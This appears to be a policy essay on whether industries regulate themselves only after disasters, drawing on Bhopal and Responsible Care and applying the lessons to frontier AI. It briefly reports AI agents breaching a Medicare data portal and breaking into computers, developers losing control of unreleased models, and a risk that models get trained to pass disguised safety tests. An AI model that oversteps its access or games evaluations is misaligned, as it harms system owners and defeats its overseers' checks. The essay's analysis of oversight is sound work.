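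Press coverage may also have changed. The sample has about one accident a year before Bhopal, three a year in the late 1980s and more than six a year after that. Chemical plants probably didn't become six times as dangerous. More likely, newspapers became more interested or the databases covered more newspapers. If so, the early accidents in the sample would be the most alarming ones and should have done the most damage to other companies. They did less damage than those after Bhopal, which makes the rise after Bhopal more believable. But the change in coverage makes the fall after 1989 less believable, because the later accidents may have been milder in ways that a count of deaths and injuries doesn't capture.

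Several other things happened around the time Responsible Care began. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, but that should have made investors more nervous about accidents. The government published its first figures on toxic releases that June, so investors had less to discover about each company. In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act and amended the Clean Air Act, adding rules to prevent chemical accidents. Once lawmakers have written the rules, another accident is less likely to bring new ones, so investors have less to fear from it. This could have reduced spillover harm even without Responsible Care.

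People may also simply have been forgetting Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the leak to their model, but this made no significant difference.

Their better answer to most of these objections is that the improvement was mostly limited to accidents at member companies, whereas new laws and fading memories should have affected every accident. Once the model allowed for this difference, the remaining industry-wide improvement was only 0.27 points and no longer statistically significant. In a version that also controlled for anything particular to each year, accidents at members became 1.43 points less harmful to other companies, relative to accidents at non-members.

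This comparison also depends on very few accidents. Members had most of the accidents in the sample before 1990, and the published averages imply that non-members had only about four. The result is good evidence that the program helped, but the estimate could be far off if one or two of those accidents were unusual.

### A stronger shared interest, and a way to satisfy it cheaply

If the estimates are roughly right, Bhopal almost quadrupled the stock-market loss a chemical company suffered when another company had an accident. Share prices don't show why, but investors may have feared new laws, lost sales, lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. One insurance broker said at the time that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no". Part of the increase may therefore reflect the threat of legislation. It is still an effect of the disaster, because it appeared after 1984 and the industry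 had already been unpopular for years.

Suppose such a change raises the benefit of a shared program from 100 to 400 while its cost remains 10. By Olson's formula, an average firm among 180 would then gain 2.2, still too little to justify paying for the program alone. But a leading company with 5 percent of the benefit would gain 20 instead of 5, which would make the program worth founding. A disaster can therefore give a few large companies reason to act while the rest still have an incentive to free-ride.

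This is close to what happened. Lenox found that the companies that stayed out of Responsible Care tended to be small or make few chemicals. They lost little by staying out. Barnett and King found that members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, since the program worked by limiting the damage that members' own accidents did to everyone. They admit that this makes it hard to explain why companies joined. One suggestion is that chemical companies are one another's best customers, so a large one can press its suppliers to join, but only anecdotes support this.

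Barnett and King think the program limited the damage by communicating with the public, though this is also uncertain. Its first set of rules was about informing the public. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." When an accident did happen, the association could quickly provide information and expert help. Barnett and King didn't measure this communication directly, but it fits their results. A company could do all of it without releasing less pollution.

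That would explain how the program could protect share prices while the studies of emissions found no benefit. Investors care what an accident will cost the companies they own. If neighbors and lawmakers are less alarmed by it, the expected cost falls, whether or not the plants have become safer. Barnett and King suggest that researchers who called such programs failures may have misunderstood their purpose. That may be right, but it doesn't mean the programs reduce harm. The Tuck School of Business reported King's worry that such programs will win "undue credence" from regulators and the public.

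It may even have made real improvement less likely. Bhopal had given chemical companies a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants, because they were all paying for one another's accidents. By 1990 or soon after, they had largely stopped paying, and much of that reason had gone.

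## What does the corrected inference imply for frontier AI?

A disaster can give an industry several things that seem to help it regulate itself, such as a threat of new laws and a reason for companies to care about one another's mistakes. Industries can sometimes get these things in other ways. If that is right, AI developers don't have to wait for a disaster to regulate themselves well. A disaster also wouldn't guarantee good self-regulation, as Bhopal showed.

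A disaster might not even bring a crackdown. Trout points out that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat frontier AI as critical to the economy and national security. After an accident, the government might therefore offer the companies favorable loans or contracts to help them recover. Companies that expect such help have less reason to be careful, a problem known as charity hazard.

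Newcomers may also feel little loyalty to a body created in response to an old disaster. In April, 47 years after Three Mile Island, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups were balking at joining INPO.

### Can AI companies act before the accident?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks they can. He starts from the fact that a catastrophe caused by one developer would hurt all of them. Nuclear accidents had this effect even across borders. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, and accidents abroad fueled successful anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland. Each AI company is therefore tempted to free-ride on the others' caution.

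Good intentions don't solve the problem. Suppose several developers could each release a model that is in fact dangerous, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* developers releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5 percent, the chance is 5 percent for one developer, 26 percent for six and 64 percent for twenty. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. To avoid it, developers have to share what they know and check one another's decisions.

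Nuclear operators set up arrangements of this kind only after an accident, but Trout sees no reason why AI developers can't do so before one, since they already share the risk. He doesn't expect them to do it unprompted, because rivals find it hard to trust one another and have to worry about antitrust law. He wants the government to make developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own. The insurer would inspect its members, who could vote for its board and so have some say over one another's conduct. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the idea. Still, the New England mill owners did something similar without a founding disaster, though the danger they faced was much smaller.

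But companies may not act on a shared risk until they have seen what it can do. The best evidence for this is in one of Trout's own footnotes. In 1975 Congress changed the law on nuclear liability so that every operator in the country had to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than the first layer of insurance would cover. This gave operators a financial stake in one another's safety four years before Three Mile Island, yet they created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective safety body until the accident.

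Trout notes that these contributions were due only after a disaster, whereas operators later paid premiums in advance. Operators can more easily ignore a payment they may never have to make than a bill that comes every year. But the premiums followed soon after the accident, so we can't tell from the nuclear industry's history whether the premiums or the accident made operators take the risk seriously. Chemical companies' share prices give the reply some further support, because investors seem to have reacted more strongly to other companies' accidents after Bhopal than before it.

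AI executives at least talk as if they feel exposed. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Amodei also called for slower development, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called such warnings "irresponsible".

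Investors' reactions would be better evidence than executives' speeches. Anthropic went public in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so researchers could now repeat Barnett and King's study of chemical accidents by checking whether shares in Anthropic and Google's parent company fall when an OpenAI agent causes damage. They might not, because customers could leave OpenAI for its rivals.

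Even if companies feel exposed, they may respond by hiding information. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damning information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI companies face the same temptation. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

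### The threat of new laws

The table rates AI on the conditions that seemed to matter in other industries. The ratings are rough judgments. Of these conditions, penalties best fit the evidence from those industries, and AI rates worst on them.

| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat of legislation | Fairly strong and growing |
| Shared exposure | Real, but companies may not feel it strongly |
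| Few companies | Yes |
| Similar technology | Yes |
| Little competition | No |
| Outside checks | Promised |
| Penalties for members | None announced |

As recently as September, the threat of legislation in the United States looked weak. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of September, President Trump still opposed legislation, and the Speaker of the House called consensus "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

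*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most of it takes effect after 18 months |
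| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release | No Republican sponsor |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | The least prescriptive of the three | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act also had bipartisan support when it first appeared in July. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led it, has not formally joined the revised version.

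Democrats take control of Congress in January, so these proposals have a better chance of a vote than the summer's bills did, though Trump could still veto them. A company planning only two years ahead might reasonably bet that no strict federal law will pass, but one planning further ahead has more to worry about. A poll commissioned by Hashim and colleagues' publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

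The threat also comes from outside the United States. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September. Australia is planning a law after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance system, in June. The government learned of the breach only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

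The Australian case is good evidence that an incident doesn't have to be a disaster to create a threat of legislation. People who already distrust an industry may react strongly to a small accident, particularly if they learn about it three months late.

### A few companies in a fierce race

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of safety commitments at the White House in September. Six companies can negotiate much more easily than the 60 or so organizations that had to join INPO, and each has a large enough share of the industry to gain a good deal from protecting its reputation. Their most advanced systems all rely on large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, so a failure at one company is often a useful warning to the others.

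Competition is the main structural problem. Trout argues that it pushes companies to fix some safety problems and neglect others. A chatbot that invents facts annoys customers, so a company that fixes the problem will win business. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, because they can't see the difference, and the money spent on it could have paid for a more capable model. Many AI executives also seem to believe that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will shape the future of humanity, so they would be hard to persuade to slow down for a rival's inspectors.

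Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority than it did. When the question listed biased AI decisions as an example of a safety problem, the total was the same but fewer people answered "much more". He takes the drop as a sign that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The drop is suggestive, but changing a question's wording can affect answers for other reasons.

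The competitors also disagree about whether to have a shared body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asked whose interests the rules would protect. He has a point, since large companies can afford tests that might ruin a small company, but a small developer would also object to rules that were entirely justified.

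Holdouts matter because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose six developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and three of them join a body that catches every such mistake by its members. The chance that somebody releases the model falls only from 26 to 14 percent, because the three outside the body can still make that mistake.

Competing companies can form a shared body, as the brands in the Bangladesh Accord did. But the Accord's inspectors visited suppliers, not the brands themselves. INPO borrows inspectors from other utilities, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks watching how it trains a model. AI companies would probably need independent inspectors.

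### Auditors without penalties

The White House agreement, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, does provide for independent review. Companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Independent auditors are to assess the companies, and a committee of independent board members is to review internal reports on the controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

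The biggest gap is enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse, but according to Duball he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which had used undercover teenagers to check whether shops enforced video game ratings.

The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire their auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies therefore have to choose auditors before they know what minimum those auditors should expect. That may not matter much if the standards are good.

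Responsible Care is a more serious reason for doubt. Its auditors certified management practices, and their audits had no discernible effect on pollution. An AI company could likewise have excellent committees and records while its agents keep breaking into other people's computers. An audit is more likely to help if it also tests the models.

The government may have more power than the agreement suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If officials can already hold up a release informally, developers have a strong reason to satisfy them. But a company can't easily predict how officials will use that power, and the next administration might drop it.

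### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The best test of AI self-regulation may be a body that doesn't exist yet. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like it.

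Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a body with Anthropic and Google. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

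The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. A summary by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), adds that the Authority would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The founders were still discussing whether it should test models itself, as a center in the Commerce Department does now, and had not set out any enforcement powers. It is unclear whether they have settled these questions since September or are still on schedule.

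Without government oversight, the Authority would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and federal supervision. As planned, it looks more like the weak voluntary committee that stock dealers had before the Maloney Act.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The three main explanations of effective self-regulation make different predictions about the Authority.

| Situation | If a disaster is necessary | If the threat of legislation drives it | If penalties and outside checks decide |
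|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing much changes | Ineffective | As strict as it has to be to satisfy lawmakers | Ineffective |
| The bills fail and companies stop expecting a law | Ineffective | Weakens or never opens | Depends on its penalties and checks |
| It gets real penalties and checks without a disaster | Still ineffective | Effective only while a law seems likely | Effective |
| A disaster happens but it gets no penalties | May become effective | Becomes more active | Still ineffective |

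If the Authority opens in 2027 without penalties and achieves little, that won't prove that AI companies need a disaster first, because the explanation based on penalties predicts the same failure. The most informative outcome would be for the Authority to get real penalties and outside checks without a disaster. Success would then refute the claim that a disaster is necessary, at least for the kinds of harm that researchers could measure.

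This could happen through legislation. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent organizations to test models, and the Authority plans to certify auditors, so Congress could decide to recognize only auditors the Authority has certified. Large customers or insurers could also refuse to deal with a developer that fails an audit. A new law would strengthen the Authority but make it harder to evaluate, because the government would probably start enforcing its own rules at the same time, as the NRC did when INPO was new.

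Four kinds of evidence would help to judge whether the Authority works. Expulsions are the most dramatic but not the most useful, because a body whose members behave well would expel nobody. Responsible Care's failure to expel anyone for years was a bad sign because many of its members were doing badly. It would be more convincing than an expulsion if the Authority made one of its founders delay a profitable model.

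Published audits would let outsiders check the Authority's judgments, especially if some companies failed their audits. INPO keeps its grades secret and probably works anyway, so secrecy wouldn't prove that the Authority was weak.

Disclosure to regulators is easier to measure. Australia waited about three months to learn of the Medicare breach. Under the pre-emption model, companies have little reason to volunteer bad news that makes a law more likely. If members began to report such incidents within days, including ones that nobody else would have discovered, that would suggest they were doing more than trying to placate Congress.

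Incident rates matter most but are easy to misread. Suppose companies have 100 serious incidents a year and report 20 percent of them. The Authority then cuts the number to 60 and persuades companies to report 60 percent. Incidents have fallen by 40 percent, but reported incidents have risen from 20 to 36. Researchers also need to allow for how much people use AI agents, because twice as many agents will cause more incidents even if each is somewhat safer.

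A good solution would be to copy the FTC's undercover shoppers. Independent testers could regularly give every company's agents the same tasks, including some that tempt them to break into a system, and publish how often each company's agents do so. The testers would have to change the tasks often and disguise them, or developers might train their models to pass the test. Comparing members with companies outside the Authority would also help, though with so few companies any difference could easily be due to one unusual developer.

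If the Authority succeeds, somebody will probably claim that its founding disaster was the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI, and Duball credits it with setting off the latest push for safety. It may well have helped, but a lawsuit and widespread alarm don't make it a severe accident or a collapse of the industry.

### What would waiting cost?

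Waiting for a disaster before attempting self-regulation would be a mistake, even if a disaster greatly improved the chances of success. A failed attempt now doesn't stop companies from trying again later. When WANO's members tightened a weak system after Fukushima, they already had an organization to build on.

The first AI disaster could also be a bad way for the industry to learn. Three Mile Island was nearly ideal for learning because it terrified the industry without killing anyone at the time, and investigators could work out what had gone wrong. Trout's examples of catastrophic AI risks include criminals using AI to make biological weapons, and agents causing mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. Companies would learn something from a disaster like that, but the harm would be appalling, and governments would probably not leave the response to an industry body.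 If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn anything. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of that happening within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent.

The lessons might not last long either. American utilities ran the same reactors for decades after Three Mile Island, so a better valve or training program remained useful. AI developers replace their models far more often, and a lesson about one model may not apply to its successor. Small incidents are more useful because there are more of them. If AI companies shared the details of breaches like the ones in 2026, they could learn from them as the New England mill insurers learned from minor fires.

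The better argument against setting up the Authority now is that it might stop Congress from passing a law. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of a severe AI accident is 5 percent a year, and either an effective Authority or an effective law would halve it, with no extra benefit from having both. Suppose also that the Authority has a 20 percent chance of being effective, and Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing an effective law immediately.

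| What happens | Chance of a severe accident within ten years |
|---|---|
| No Authority and no chance of a law | 40% |
| Authority, but no chance of a law | 37% |
| No Authority, but Congress may pass a law | 35% |
| Authority, and Congress may still pass a law | 32% |

If the Authority doesn't affect what Congress does, creating it reduces the risk from 35 to 32 percent. If it leads Congress to drop the idea of a law, the risk rises from 35 to 37 percent. Congress dropping the idea is a serious possibility, because experiments have found that even modest voluntary programs can make people less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The three founders could make that outcome less likely by asking Congress for the federal oversight they originally wanted.
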